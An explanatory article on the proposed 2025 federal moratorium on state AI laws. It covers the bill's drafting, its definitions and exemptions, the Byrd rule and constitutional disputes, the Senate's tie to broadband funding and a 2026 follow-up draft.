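# The Proposed Ten-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws in the One Big Beautiful Bill (2025)

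## Where the proposal came from and what it was meant to do

The AI moratorium was a provision of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the 2025 budget bill that contained President Donald Trump's tax and spending program. It would have barred US states, counties and cities from enforcing most of their laws on artificial intelligence for ten years. The House of Representatives passed the bill with the moratorium included on May 22, 2025. Senate Republicans rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money, and at the end of June Senators Ted Cruz of Texas and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed to shorten it to five years. The deal collapsed, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. The bill became law without it.

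### Why a budget bill

Under the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, which lawyers call preemption. Congress can also preempt state laws expressly, by writing into a statute that states may not enforce laws of a certain kind. The moratorium was an example of express preemption, as Frazier and Thierer (2025), two of its supporters, explain in their guide *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*.

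An ordinary bill to that effect had little chance. Senators can hold up most bills by prolonging debate indefinitely, known as a filibuster, and ending one takes 60 of the 100 senators. Inside Global Tech's *House Republicans Push for 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws* (2025) pointed out that Republicans held 53 seats, so they would have needed at least seven Democrats. Technology companies had already spent years seeking a federal privacy law that would override state laws and had never found 60 votes for one, according to *Congress' Plan to Break Up the Patchwork of State AI Laws* (2025) from MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. To pass a federal AI law, Congress would also have had to agree on what the federal rules should be, a step it could skip by only banning state enforcement.

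Budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass bills on spending, revenue and the federal debt limit by a simple majority, with limited time for debate. The Senate's Byrd rule is meant to keep everything else out of such bills. Frazier and Thierer thought the moratorium was most vulnerable under two of the rule's six tests, which exclude a provision if it has no effect on the budget or if that effect is "merely incidental" to some other aim. The Senate parliamentarian advises on whether a provision complies with the rule. Keeping one that doesn't takes 60 votes instead of a simple majority.

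To tie the ban to the budget, House Republicans put it in the same section as a $500 million appropriation for the Commerce Department to modernize federal computer systems with commercial AI. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, told colleagues that the moratorium would "safeguard" that money. People in both parties saw that the link was thin. The National Conference of State Legislatures, a bipartisan body that serves lawmakers in all 50 states, warned the House committee that the ban could violate the Byrd rule, which restricts non-budget provisions in reconciliation bills. Senator John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, said the ban sounded to him like a policy change and was unlikely to survive. Senate Republicans later rewrote the ban to tie it to broadband money, and the parliamentarian cleared that version.

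### The "learning period"

A year earlier, in May 2024, Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had published an essay calling for a "learning period" moratorium on AI regulation. He attached it to his June testimony to Congress's Joint Economic Committee, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth and Improve Governance* (2024). Thierer wanted Congress to block new general-purpose AI regulators, licensing schemes and open-ended liability for algorithms, and to preempt "confusing" state and local rules. The pause was meant to give small firms and open-source developers room to grow, and to give officials time to find out which problems needed new law. Existing laws, such as those on civil rights and consumer protection, would stay in force.

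The House bill omitted two features of that essay. Thierer's pause also applied to new federal mandates, whereas the House text bound only states and localities. Thierer also expected exemptions for fields that states have traditionally governed, naming education, insurance and law enforcement. The essay did not specify a length for the pause.

On April 3, 2025, Thierer put the idea to a working group of the House Energy and Commerce Committee in comments titled *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2025). He would have preferred comprehensive preemption but doubted that Congress could agree on what a federal framework should contain, so he offered a time-limited pause as "a way out of this predicament." He wanted the moratorium to target any law like California's SB 1047, a bill on the largest AI models that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed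 in 2024. He also wanted it to target Colorado's 2024 law against discrimination by AI systems and similar bills in other states.

In *Why Both Sides Are Right—and Wrong—About A Moratorium on State AI Laws*, the journalist Gideon Lichfield (2025) read Thierer's original proposal as a limit on rules for companies that develop AI, and thought the House had expanded it considerably to cover rules on how people use AI. His reading fits the 2024 essay but fits the April comments less well, since Colorado's law also covers businesses that deploy AI systems.

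### The 1998 precedent

The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 was Thierer's main model and later Cruz's. On May 8, 2025, Cruz chaired a Senate Commerce Committee hearing with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and executives from Microsoft, the chipmaker AMD and the computing firm CoreWeave. According to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025), Cruz said in his opening statement that Congress had enacted "a 10-year internet tax moratorium" in 1998 so that state laws would not "balkanize" online commerce.

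Congress set the Internet Tax Freedom Act's moratorium at three years, shorter than the ten proposed for state AI laws. It ran from October 1998 to October 2001, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2016).

| | Internet Tax Freedom Act, 1998 | House moratorium, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What states could not do | Put new taxes on internet access, or multiple or discriminatory taxes on electronic commerce | Enforce laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, with exceptions |
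| First term | Three years | Ten years |
| State measures already in place | Thirteen states could keep taxing internet access | Ban applied to existing laws too |
| Study of the question | A commission with 18 months to examine internet taxation | None |

The 1998 act limited state taxes on one service, internet access. States could still regulate what people and companies did online through fraud law, privacy law or any other measure short of a tax. Supporters cited the act to show that Congress can hold states back from a young market without replacing their rules with a federal scheme, and it is a good precedent for that narrower claim. It is a weak precedent for suspending the regulation of a whole technology. The House also left out the part of the act that most resembles a learning period, a commission with a deadline.

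Congress later extended the act eight times and made its ban on access taxes permanent in 2016. Supporters can take that as a sign of success, but it gave state legislators reason to doubt that a ten-year ban would end after ten years.

Thierer's other precedent, a 2004 law on commercial human spaceflight, fits worse, because it restrained federal regulators and left the states alone.

At the end of the May 8 hearing, Cruz asked the four executives whether they would support a "10 year learning period" for state AI regulation or some other form of preemption. None of them endorsed the ten years. Altman was "not sure what a 10 year learning period means" but said he liked the sound of a single federal approach with a light touch. Lisa Su of AMD wanted an "aligned federal approach with really thoughtful regulation," and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave agreed with both of them. Brad Smith of Microsoft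 came closest to endorsing it, speaking of "giving the country time" and letting the federal government lead on product safety and pre-release reviews. The executives were asking for a national policy, but the House text released three days later did not contain one.

### Passage through the House

Representative Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, the Republican chairman of the Energy and Commerce Committee, released the text on Sunday, May 11. Guthrie told reporters that the language came from Obernolte and members of the House AI Task Force, a bipartisan group that Obernolte had helped lead, according to Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition* (2025). Thierer had sent the learning-period proposal to Guthrie's committee less than six weeks before the release. The timing suggests that the drafters may have worked from his proposal, but does not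 prove it.

The committee took up the text on May 13 in a 26-hour session. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat, moved to strike the moratorium as an "unprecedented giveaway to Big Tech." *Full Committee Markup* (2025) records that the amendment failed by 24 votes to 29 and that the committee then approved that part of the bill by 29 to 24. Obernolte defended the ban partly on the grounds that it would help the federal government. Without it, he argued, an agency working in all 50 states would have to "navigate this labyrinth of regulation," as would private firms. Guthrie conceded that the committee did not yet have the national standard that everyone said they wanted, but said "we're hopefully going to find a solution." Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, replied that the task force had spent two years on proposals, that Congress had passed none of them, and that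 a moratorium would ensure continued inaction.

The committee held its hearing on state AI regulation on May 21, a week after it had voted. The House Budget Committee had rejected the whole bill on May 16, but Republicans revived it. According to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, tried and failed to have the moratorium removed in the Rules Committee. The House passed the bill by a single vote on the morning of May 22. The margin is a poor measure of support for the moratorium, which took up a few paragraphs in a bill of more than 1,000 pages on taxes, Medicaid and much else.

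### Conflicting rules, and the count of 1,000 bills

The moratorium's text did not state a purpose, so its aims have to be inferred from its supporters' arguments. Their first concern was what they called a patchwork of state laws. Thierer complained that state bills defined terms such as "high-risk" and "consequential decisions" differently, and that many also had different definitions of "artificial intelligence." A company selling one product nationwide might have to comply with all of them.

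Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, opposed the ban but agreed that a patchwork of state laws was bad for business and consumers, according to Privacy Daily's *House Republican AI Moratorium Doesn't Block Consumer Protection Claims* (2025). Lichfield argued that building codes and road rules are also a patchwork, and that most state AI laws are more like speed limits than rules on how to build a car.

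The number that supporters cited most was 1,000. Frazier and Thierer (2025) wrote in *1,000 AI Bills* on May 9 that lawmakers had introduced that many AI bills since January, or almost eight a day. MultiState's mid-May count of 1,009 supports the figure, but few of those bills had become law. The firm counted 99 AI laws enacted in all of 2024, about one in eight of the 743 bills that Thierer gives for that year. By mid-May 2025 it had counted 61, or roughly one in sixteen of that year's bills, though many legislatures had not finished their work.

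The total also varies by source. The Washington Examiner's *Ban on AI regulations tucked into 'big, beautiful bill' could be deleted* (2025) reported in May that the National Conference of State Legislatures had found more than 550 AI bills that year.

Some of the enacted laws also placed no burden on developers. Deepfakes, meaning fabricated images, audio or video of real people, were the most common subject, and many of those laws punish the person who spreads the fake. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that opposed the ban, wrote in *The House Is Close To Passing a Moratorium on State Efforts* (2025) that a list of broad AI statutes for private companies included only five enacted laws. Only Colorado's had drawn fierce criticism from industry, and it was not due to take full effect until February 2026. The 1,000 bills are therefore evidence of how much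 state legislators wanted to act, but weak evidence of what companies had to comply with at the time. Supporters could fairly answthat the moratorium was meant to take effect before state laws accumulated.

### Small firms and China

Supporters argued that startups, unlike large companies, often cannot pay lawyers to follow 50 legislatures. This was probably their best argument, and Lichfield, who opposed the House version, largely accepted it, noting that the European Union was preparing to scale back its privacy law after small firms struggled with it. But there was little direct evidence from the states. At the May 21 hearing, Thierer cited figures showing that European businesses spend about 40% of their IT budgets on regulatory compliance, though those figures cover far more than AI and come from a different legal system. Colorado's law was not yet in force, so nobody could have measured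 its cost. Opponents also pointed out that the companies asking for preemption included Google, Meta and OpenAI.

Supporters argued that European-style rules would slow American developers and let China take the lead. When Cruz asked the May 8 witnesses about a system in which government must approve AI models in advance, Altman called the prospect "disastrous." Few state laws at the time required such approval. Senator Tim Sheehy asked the same witnesses for the five words they most needed to hear from government to win the race, and their answers concerned electricians, AI education, large construction projects, faster innovation and supply chains. State law may well matter to the competition, but these answers suggest it was not among the witnesses' highest priorities. The Center for American Progress countered that unaddressed harms could destroy public trust and slow the adoption of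 AI that supporters wanted.

### Who should decide, and for how long

Obernolte argued that AI crosses state lines and that Article I of the Constitution gives Congress the job of regulating interstate commerce. Few opponents denied that Congress had the power to set national rules, although a group of Democratic state lawmakers argued that this ban was broad enough to violate the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers not given to the federal government. The larger complaint was that Congress would displace state laws without setting national rules to replace them. Blackburn, whose home state protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices, said that "until we pass something that is federally preemptive, we can't call for a moratorium."

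Supporters answered that the gap was smaller than it looked, because laws against fraud, discrimination and defective products also apply to AI. Those laws do cover many harms, but it is unclear what would happen with harms that earlier lawmakers did not foresee. Supporters also argued, in an essay published by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), that state activity lets members of Congress avoid hard decisions and that a pause would force them to act. Ocasio-Cortez and Conner predicted the opposite. Their prediction seems more likely to be right, because Congress had passed only one AI law since the start of 2023, the TAKE IT DOWN Act on nonconsensual intimate images, and a ten-year ban would have put very little pressure on anyone in its early years.

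Even some people sympathetic to the moratorium worried about its ten-year length. Governor Jared Polis of Colorado, a Democrat whom Obernolte cited as an ally, reportedly wanted a shorter pause. ChatGPT had been out for two and a half years when the House voted, and the ban would have run until 2035.

Opponents also made the old argument that states are laboratories, where one legislature's mistake does less harm than a national one and a success can spread. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, used it against his own party's bill. Frazier and Thierer replied that states could still experiment with laws that treat all technologies alike. But Congress would learn little from such laws about AI-specific rules, which it would one day have to choose among. Supporters had called the moratorium a learning period, and Lichfield argued that there was hardly a better way to learn than to run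 50 experiments at once.

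## What the House text banned and what it exempted

The moratorium was easy to miss in subsection (c) of section 43201, titled "Artificial Intelligence and Information Technology Modernization Initiative." AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, summarizes the section as a $500 million appropriation and does not mention the ban.

The House's *H.R. 1* gave the Commerce Department that money for fiscal year 2025 and kept it available until September 30, 2034. The department could use it to replace old business systems, adopt AI models that made its own work more efficient, and improve its cybersecurity. In Hendrix (2025), *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favors light regulation, described the ban as a narrow measure to make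 this spending effective. But the ban, in subsection (c), did not mention the money. It covered state laws unrelated to anything Commerce might buy, and because it ran for ten years from enactment, it would have continued for months after the money expired.

### What states could no longer enforce

Under subsection (c), no state or "political subdivision thereof" could enforce any of its laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems that had "entered into interstate commerce." Political subdivisions include counties, cities and school districts. Matthew Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, pointed out that a school board could not have stopped students from using a chatbot to draft their papers.

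The ban applied only to enforcement, so legislatures could still have passed AI laws, and existing laws would have become enforceable again after ten years. The bill created no agency to police the ban. Companies would have invoked it in court, either as a defense when sued or by suing first to block a state law.

Brody (2025) argued in *The Big Beautiful Bill Could Decimate Legal Accountability for Tech* that "enforce" also covered lawsuits between private parties, because a state court uses the state's power when it applies state law. He relied on *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), in which the Supreme Court applied the First Amendment to a libel suit for the same reason. If Brody was right, the moratorium might have prevented patients from suing over a wrong diagnosis by medical software.

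Some accounts of the moratorium quote a shorter version, which the Energy and Commerce Committee approved the week before the House vote. *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, an unsigned paper posted on the Senate Commerce Committee's website that opposes the moratorium, reprints it. The committee version lacks the limit to interstate commerce and the exemption for laws with criminal penalties, which House Republicans added before the floor vote.

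### The definitions

| Term | Definition in the House text | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Borrowed from a 2020 federal law: a machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations or decisions" in pursuit of goals that people set | A spam filter |
| Artificial intelligence model | A "software component of an information system" that applies AI and uses computation or statistics to turn inputs into outputs | The language model behind a chatbot |
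| Artificial intelligence system | Any "data system, hardware, tool, or utility" that runs at least partly on AI | A partly self-driving car |
| Automated decision system | A process based on machine learning, statistics, "data analytics" or AI whose "simplified output" materially influences or replaces a human decision | A credit score |

None of these definitions set a minimum level of capability or computing power. Suppose a bank uses a simple statistical formula to estimate the risk that a borrower will default, and a loan officer looks at the result. The formula is an automated decision system because it is a form of "statistical modeling" and produces "a score" that influences the officer's decision, even if the bank has used it since the 1990s. The ban would have applied equally to state rules on that formula and state rules on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models.

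Brody thought that "automated decision system" amounted to "any meaningful use of a computer." That probably goes too far, since a court would likely give the words "simplified output" some meaning, and a word processor does not score or recommend anything. But even Chilson, who supported the ban, accepted that its definition of AI arguably covered advanced spreadsheets and databases.

The words "hardware" and "utility" led to a separate dispute over data centers. In May 2025 the National Conference of State Legislatures warned that the ban would weaken state control over where companies build them. Center for American Progress Action's *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments’ Ability*, a 2026 campaign report, repeated the charge against House members who were by then promising voters local control. The report points out that the exemptions mentioned zoning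 and permitting, which mostly concern buildings. This is decent evidence that the drafters had physical facilities in mind, but it does not show that every rule on a data center's water or electricity would count as regulating an "artificial intelligence system."

### One "and" in the exemptions

The bill's rule of construction listed the laws that states could go on enforcing. Paragraph (A) exempted a law on these conditions:

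- **Purpose:** Its "primary purpose and effect" is to remove legal obstacles to AI, or to streamline procedures such as permitting in a way that helps people adopt it.
- **Equal treatment:** It puts no substantive requirement on AI, including civil liability and taxes, with two exceptions. The requirement may come from federal law, or from a "generally applicable law" that treats non-AI systems with "comparable functions" in the same manner.
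- **Fees:** Any fee or bond is reasonable, reflects costs and treats AI like comparable systems.

Supporters said that the equal-treatment condition protected ordinary law, such as negligence or consumer fraud law. But Weil (2025), a law professor at Touro University, wrote in *The House Reconciliation Bill’s AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule* that neither the House text nor the committee version appeared to exempt generally applicable law. Brody and Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union explained why. The drafters had joined the conditions with "and," so a law had to meet all of them. Negligence law treats AI and other products alike and charges no fees, but its purpose is not to help people deploy AI, so it fails the purpose condition and is not exempt.

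Venzke doubted that this was just a mistake, because the House had revised the provision between committee and floor, merging two purpose conditions into one, and had still kept the "and".

Replacing "and" with "or" would not have solved the problem. As Brody noted, most laws charge no special fee for AI, so the fee condition alone would have exempted them from the ban. Supporters described a different exemption, which the drafters could have written but did not. It would have covered any law that either eased the use of AI or met both the equal-treatment and fee conditions.

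Frazier and Thierer listed the conditions as if each were a separate exception. Their better argument was that a general law might never have fallen under the ban. Chilson similarly argued that a law that doesn't single out AI isn't a law "regulating" AI and needs no exemption. Frazier and Thierer added that courts sometimes presume that Congress does not mean to displace the states' traditional powers unless it makes that purpose clear. They acknowledged debate over whether this presumption applies to express preemption, and the Supreme Court had rejected it for such cases in 2016.

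Venzke replied that regulating something means controlling it by rules, whether or not the rules single it out. Speed limits, for example, regulate trucks even though they also apply to cars. The bill's structure supports his reading, since an exemption for generally applicable laws would have had little use if the ban did not cover them.

The opponents had the stronger case on the wording, but they might still have lost in court. Supporters insisted that they did not want to suspend consumer protection law, and one House member told critics to "read the freaking bill." Judges might have looked for a way to avoid a result that the bill's supporters had disavowed. Either way, companies and states would have spent years litigating the question.

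Even a better-drafted exemption would have left the problem of "comparable functions." Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports observed that some uses of AI, such as realistic deepfakes and self-driving cars, have no non-AI equivalent, so a court would have nothing to compare them with. "Generally applicable" is also hard to define. In *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*, Bullock (2025) found very little agreement among experts on what the phrase means for AI, and no court decisions that do much to clarify it. A law that names AI is clearly not generally applicable. It is much less clear whether the phrase covers a law that never mentions AI but that legislators passed because of it, or an old law that happens to burden AI more than other technologies.

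Paragraph (B) separately exempted any provision "to the extent that" violating it carried a criminal penalty. A state could still have prosecuted someone for using a cloned voice to commit fraud, but the victim's civil claim might have failed. The exemption would also have given legislatures a reason to add criminal penalties to civil rules, even though the bill was meant to lighten the burden on AI companies.

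### Four state laws under the ban

*Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel, June 2025) rated 16 state laws by how likely the moratorium was to void them. Haykel wrote the study for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns against preemption of state AI laws. He judged that the moratorium would likely void six of the laws, might void eight, and was unlikely to void the other two. He rated the House text together with the Senate's first draft and assumed that generally applicable laws were exempt. On Venzke's reading of the "and," more of the laws would have been at risk of being voided.

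**Illinois HB 3773** bars employers from using AI in employment decisions if the result is discrimination against protected groups, or if the AI uses zip codes as a stand-in for those groups. Employers must also tell workers when they use AI this way. Haykel rated the law "likely" to be voided because it restricts the use of AI and requires disclosures about it. That rating is hard to dispute, since the law names AI, its purpose is to protect workers, and the notice rule does not apply to a manager who reads résumés by hand.

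It is harder to say how the moratorium would have affected the Illinois Human Rights Act, which HB 3773 amends. The Act's general ban on job discrimination applies whether the bias comes from a manager or from software. If supporters were right about general laws, a rejected applicant could still have sued under that ban and would have lost only the AI-specific protections. If Venzke was right, the employer could have argued that Illinois could not enforce even the general ban against an automated decision system.

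**Texas HB 4**, a general privacy law from 2023, gives Texans the right to see, correct and delete their personal data. It also lets them opt out of profiling used for decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. The law defines profiling as "solely automated processing" that evaluates or predicts personal aspects of someone. Haykel rated the law "possibly" void because of the opt-out. He thought a court might limit the ban to laws mainly about AI, but this would conflict with the plain meaning of the ban's text.

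The rating may be too cautious for the opt-out itself, which applies only to automated processing. Almost any software that profiles people is an automated decision system under the House definition, so the law has few non-AI systems to treat "in the same manner." Thierer welcomed this part of the ban, saying it would rightly limit "backdoor AI regulation" through rules on automated decisions. Yet he and Frazier advised states worried about AI bias in lending to strengthen their discrimination laws for "all automated decision-making systems," an approach they considered technology-neutral. A state that followed this advice would have been regulating automated decision systems, one of the three things the ban named.

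**New Hampshire HB 1688** bars state agencies from using AI to manipulate, discriminate against or surveil the public. Haykel rated it "unlikely" to be voided because it did not appear to regulate AI in connection with interstate commerce. The moratorium's wording only weakly supports this, since it covered *systems* that had entered interstate commerce, and an agency that buys facial recognition software from a company in another state is using such a system.

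A stronger defense of the New Hampshire law is that courts hesitate to read a federal statute as interfering with how a state runs its own government. In *Nixon v. Missouri Municipal League* (2004), the Supreme Court considered a federal ban on state laws that kept "any entity" from offering telecommunications services. The Court held that a state could still keep its own cities from offering them, because Congress had not clearly said otherwise. Frazier and Thierer cite the same telecommunications provision as a precedent for the moratorium.

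**State autodialer laws** are older than modern AI, and Haykel did not rate them. They restrict machines that call long lists of phone numbers, often to play a recorded message. A basic autodialer calls numbers in order without predicting or scoring anything, so it probably falls outside the bill's definitions. But many call centers use predictive dialers, which time calls by estimating statistically when an agent will be free. These arguably replace a human decision about when to call, which would make them automated decision systems.

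On the supporters' reading, the autodialer laws would have survived because they apply the same rules to basic and predictive dialers. On the literal reading, they fail the purpose condition. Unless such a law carried a criminal penalty, a state could then have enforced it against basic dialers but not predictive ones, and a telemarketer could have avoided the law by switching to a predictive dialer.

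### The constitutional dispute

Some opponents argued that Congress had no power to pass the moratorium. The law firm DLA Piper noted that the proposal could face Tenth Amendment challenges on this ground, according to the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025).

The most relevant case is *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), in which the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that barred states from authorizing sports betting. The Court applied the anti-commandeering rule, under which Congress may regulate people and companies directly but may not order states to pass laws or refrain from passing them. The moratorium looked like such an order because it was a rule about what "no State" could do.

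However, the Court also explained in *Murphy* why some federal laws with similar wording are valid, citing the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which forbids states to enforce laws on airlines' prices, routes and services. The Court upheld this approach because the act in effect gives airlines a federal right to make those choices without state interference. A valid preemption law must rest on a power that the Constitution gives Congress and must be best read as regulating private parties.

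Frazier and Thierer cited the airline act as a precedent for the moratorium. Weil answered that the act was much narrower, because it displaced only economic regulation of one industry. The moratorium would have displaced state rules on privacy, public safety, elections and children's mental health, with no substantial federal policy in their place. This is a strong objection to the moratorium as policy but a weaker one to its constitutionality, because nothing in *Murphy* requires Congress to replace the state rules it removes.

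The moratorium would probably have survived a challenge over laws that regulate private companies, because a court could read it as giving those companies a federal right to build and sell AI free of most state rules. A law like New Hampshire's regulates state agencies, not private companies. If the moratorium had reached that law, Congress would have been dictating how a state governs itself, which is much closer to what the Court rejected in *Murphy*.

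### The narrower draft of June 2026

Obernolte tried again a year later, this time with Trahan, who had opposed the 2025 ban. They released a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), on June 4. Section 121 would stop states from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model." The section would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it.

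The draft avoided the House text's main drafting fault by putting its exemptions in separate sentences, so a law needed to meet only one of them. The first exemption protected laws "of general applicability" and all common-law remedies, which include negligence suits. Another protected state laws on activities "upon or after the deployment" of a model, including how people use products built on it. None of the four laws above regulates how companies develop models, so all four would probably have survived.

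The draft was at least as broad as the 2025 text in two respects. States could not "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" the laws it covered, whereas the 2025 text barred only enforcement. The draft's preemption clause also covered models of any size, although other parts of the draft applied to frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Trahan's office named some of the laws the draft would displace. They included California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of a California law on marking AI-generated content. The draft would also "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and state attorneys general would enforce federal standards instead.

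The dispute is now over the distinction between developing a model and deploying it. Bullock concluded that the draft's preemption was still broad. *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* replies that he overlooked the word "model." It argues that a company that builds an app on an existing model is developing AI but not an AI model, so states could still regulate it.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) objects that the distinction between regulating AI's use and regulating its development fails in practice. Developers control a model's training data, fine-tuning and safety techniques, so they are often the only ones who can fix a fault. Under the draft, Illinois could still penalize an employer for using a biased hiring model, but it could not require the model's developer to test it for bias first.

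## How the Senate tied the ban to broadband money

The House text would probably have failed the Byrd rule. Its only link to the budget was the $500 million for the Commerce Department's own computer systems. Weil wrote that it "strains credulity" to call a ten-year ban on state laws a necessary condition of that spending. State AI laws might raise what federal agencies pay for software, but he considered any such effect remote and incidental to the ban's purpose.

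Weil compared the ban with two Democratic proposals that the Senate parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, advised against in 2021. One would have raised the federal minimum wage. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, had found that the raise would substantially affect the budget, including tax receipts and Medicaid spending. MacDonough still judged these effects "merely incidental" to a broad change in labor policy. The other would have given legal status or work permits to some undocumented immigrants, which she reportedly called a "tremendous and enduring policy change" that outweighed its budgetary effects. The AI ban was also a major policy change, and its budgetary effect was much harder to identify.

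Republicans could have overridden the Senate parliamentarian's advice by a simple majority. But Majority Leader John Thune had already refused to overrule her on border security and taxes, calling it "totally akin to killing the filibuster."

The Byrd rule allows a provision with no budgetary effect of its own if it is a necessary term or condition of one that has such an effect. Conditions on grants to states fit this exception well because they help determine which states get the money. A Senate Commerce Committee aide told reporters that the Byrd rule was the reason for the change, according to Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition*.

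### The broadband program

Ted Cruz, who chaired the committee, attached the ban to BEAD, a $42.45 billion program that Congress created in 2021 to extend high-speed internet access. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, makes the grants to 56 states and territories. By December 2024 it had obligated all of the money, legally committing each state's share. But states could not spend most of it until Commerce approved their final plans, which they were revising in June 2025 to meet new federal rules.

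The Senate draft added $500 million to BEAD and let states use the program for AI infrastructure as well as broadband. The House bill had included a separate $500 million, but none of it would have gone to states, so Congress could not have used it to reward them for suspending their AI laws.

### From a flat ban to a "temporary pause"

The committee released its first draft on June 5, and the Transparency Coalition (TCAI) reprints it in full in *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025). The draft barred every "eligible entity", which included every state, from enforcing its AI laws for ten years. This ban was unconditional, although Republicans presented it as a condition on BEAD money and the draft included funding penalties for states that broke it.

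The Center for American Progress concluded in *The Senate's AI Ban Applies to Every State, Not Just BEAD Recipients* (2025) that the ban would have bound a state even if it refused all the broadband money. That reading is hard to fault, and it means the Senate draft had much the same Byrd rule problem as the House text.

The June 5 draft also dropped the House exemption for laws with criminal penalties. A state might still have prosecuted AI-assisted fraud under a general fraud law, but a criminal law specifically against AI-generated sexual images would no longer have been exempt. The exemption was still missing at the end of June. The draft was less strict than the House text in another respect, because a generally applicable law no longer had to treat AI the same as non-AI systems with "comparable functions."

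On the weekend of June 21, Senate Democrats announced that MacDonough had cleared a revised version, which Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025) described as a surprise. The new text called the ban a "temporary pause" and set aside $25 million of the $500 million for Commerce to negotiate bulk purchasing agreements for AI infrastructure.

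The parliamentarian gives her advice in private, so only people around the talks explained why she cleared the provision. Axios (2025) reported that the $25 million had helped, and that the CBO now estimated parts of the section would have a small effect on the budget. The Center for American Progress had predicted that even an optional condition would probably fail, because its real aim was to change state policy. MacDonough evidently accepted that the condition was tied closely enough to the money.

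Cruz published the text on June 25. The ban now applied only to states "to which amounts made available under this section are obligated" after the bill became law, so a state could in principle avoid it. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text* called the scheme an "optional $500 million state AI program" that would not affect "tech-neutral laws."

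### Taking the money, or declining it

In *The Senate’s AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025), the Center for American Progress went through the June 25 text clause by clause. Four subsections did most of the work:

- Subsection (p) barred Commerce from obligating BEAD money for the expenditures of a state, or of a "subgrantee" such as a company building its network, that did not comply with (q) and (r).
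- Subsection (q) contained the ten-year ban.
- Subsection (r) required states to certify that their subgrantees used the new purchasing agreements or had found terms that were at least as cost-effective. The Center for American Progress considered this a fairly trivial duty.
- An amendment to subsection (g) let Commerce deobligate "grant funds awarded" to a state that did not comply with (q) or (r). Commerce already had this power in cases such as waste, fraud or poor performance.

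In *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, used Utah as her example. Commerce had obligated $317 million to Utah, which requires businesses to tell consumers when they are interacting with generative AI.

Utah's share of the new money would probably have been small. It would have received about $3.5 million if the $475 million left after the set-aside had been divided in the same proportions as the original BEAD funds. If Utah had accepted the money, subsection (q) would have bound the state, and Utah would have had to certify its compliance in its regular reports.

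Utah might have penalized a company for hiding its use of a chatbot, believing that its disclosure law qualified for an exemption. If Commerce had disagreed, it could have withheld further BEAD money under (p) and used (g) to deobligate both the new $3.5 million and the original $317 million. Utah would have risked about $90 of existing funds for each new dollar. In *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary from the Institute for Law and AI, Bullock and Arnold (2025) concluded that (g) "clearly and unambiguously" reached the earlier money, and that even an unintentional violation could trigger it.

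If Utah had declined the new money, Cruz's position was that nothing would have changed. Commerce had obligated the $317 million before the bill's enactment, so (q) would not have applied to it. The text supported him to some extent, since (p) required compliance with (q) and (r) only "as applicable." But critics identified several ways in which Commerce might still have reached the old money:

- Every BEAD recipient had to certify compliance with (q) and (r), including states that wanted none of the new funds. Commerce could have rejected Utah's certification and frozen its money.
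- Utah had not yet committed its money to the companies that would build its networks. Cantwell argued that (p) blocked that step until the state complied with the ban.
- Commerce could have deobligated Utah's money for some other reason, such as poor performance. If it then obligated the money again, it would be doing so after enactment, and the ban would apply.

Bullock and Arnold relied on re-obligation, which they called only a possibility. This argument had the firmest basis in the text, although Commerce would first have needed grounds for taking the money back. Cantwell's argument about network builders was weaker because the ban mostly used "obligated" for Commerce's commitments to states and localities.

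Commerce might not have needed any of these legal routes. The Center for American Progress thought the department was more likely to hold up a state's final plan until the state agreed to the pause. Commerce had recently revoked its approval of three states' plans.

Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding* (2025) reported that Cruz's committee insisted the pause was "voluntary and not a federal mandate on states." A spokesperson for his office said that Commerce had already obligated all existing BEAD funds, and that "CBO has confirmed this applies only to the unobligated $500M." That was a reasonable answer to worries about withholding new money under (p), but it did not address (g), which concerned taking back money already obligated.

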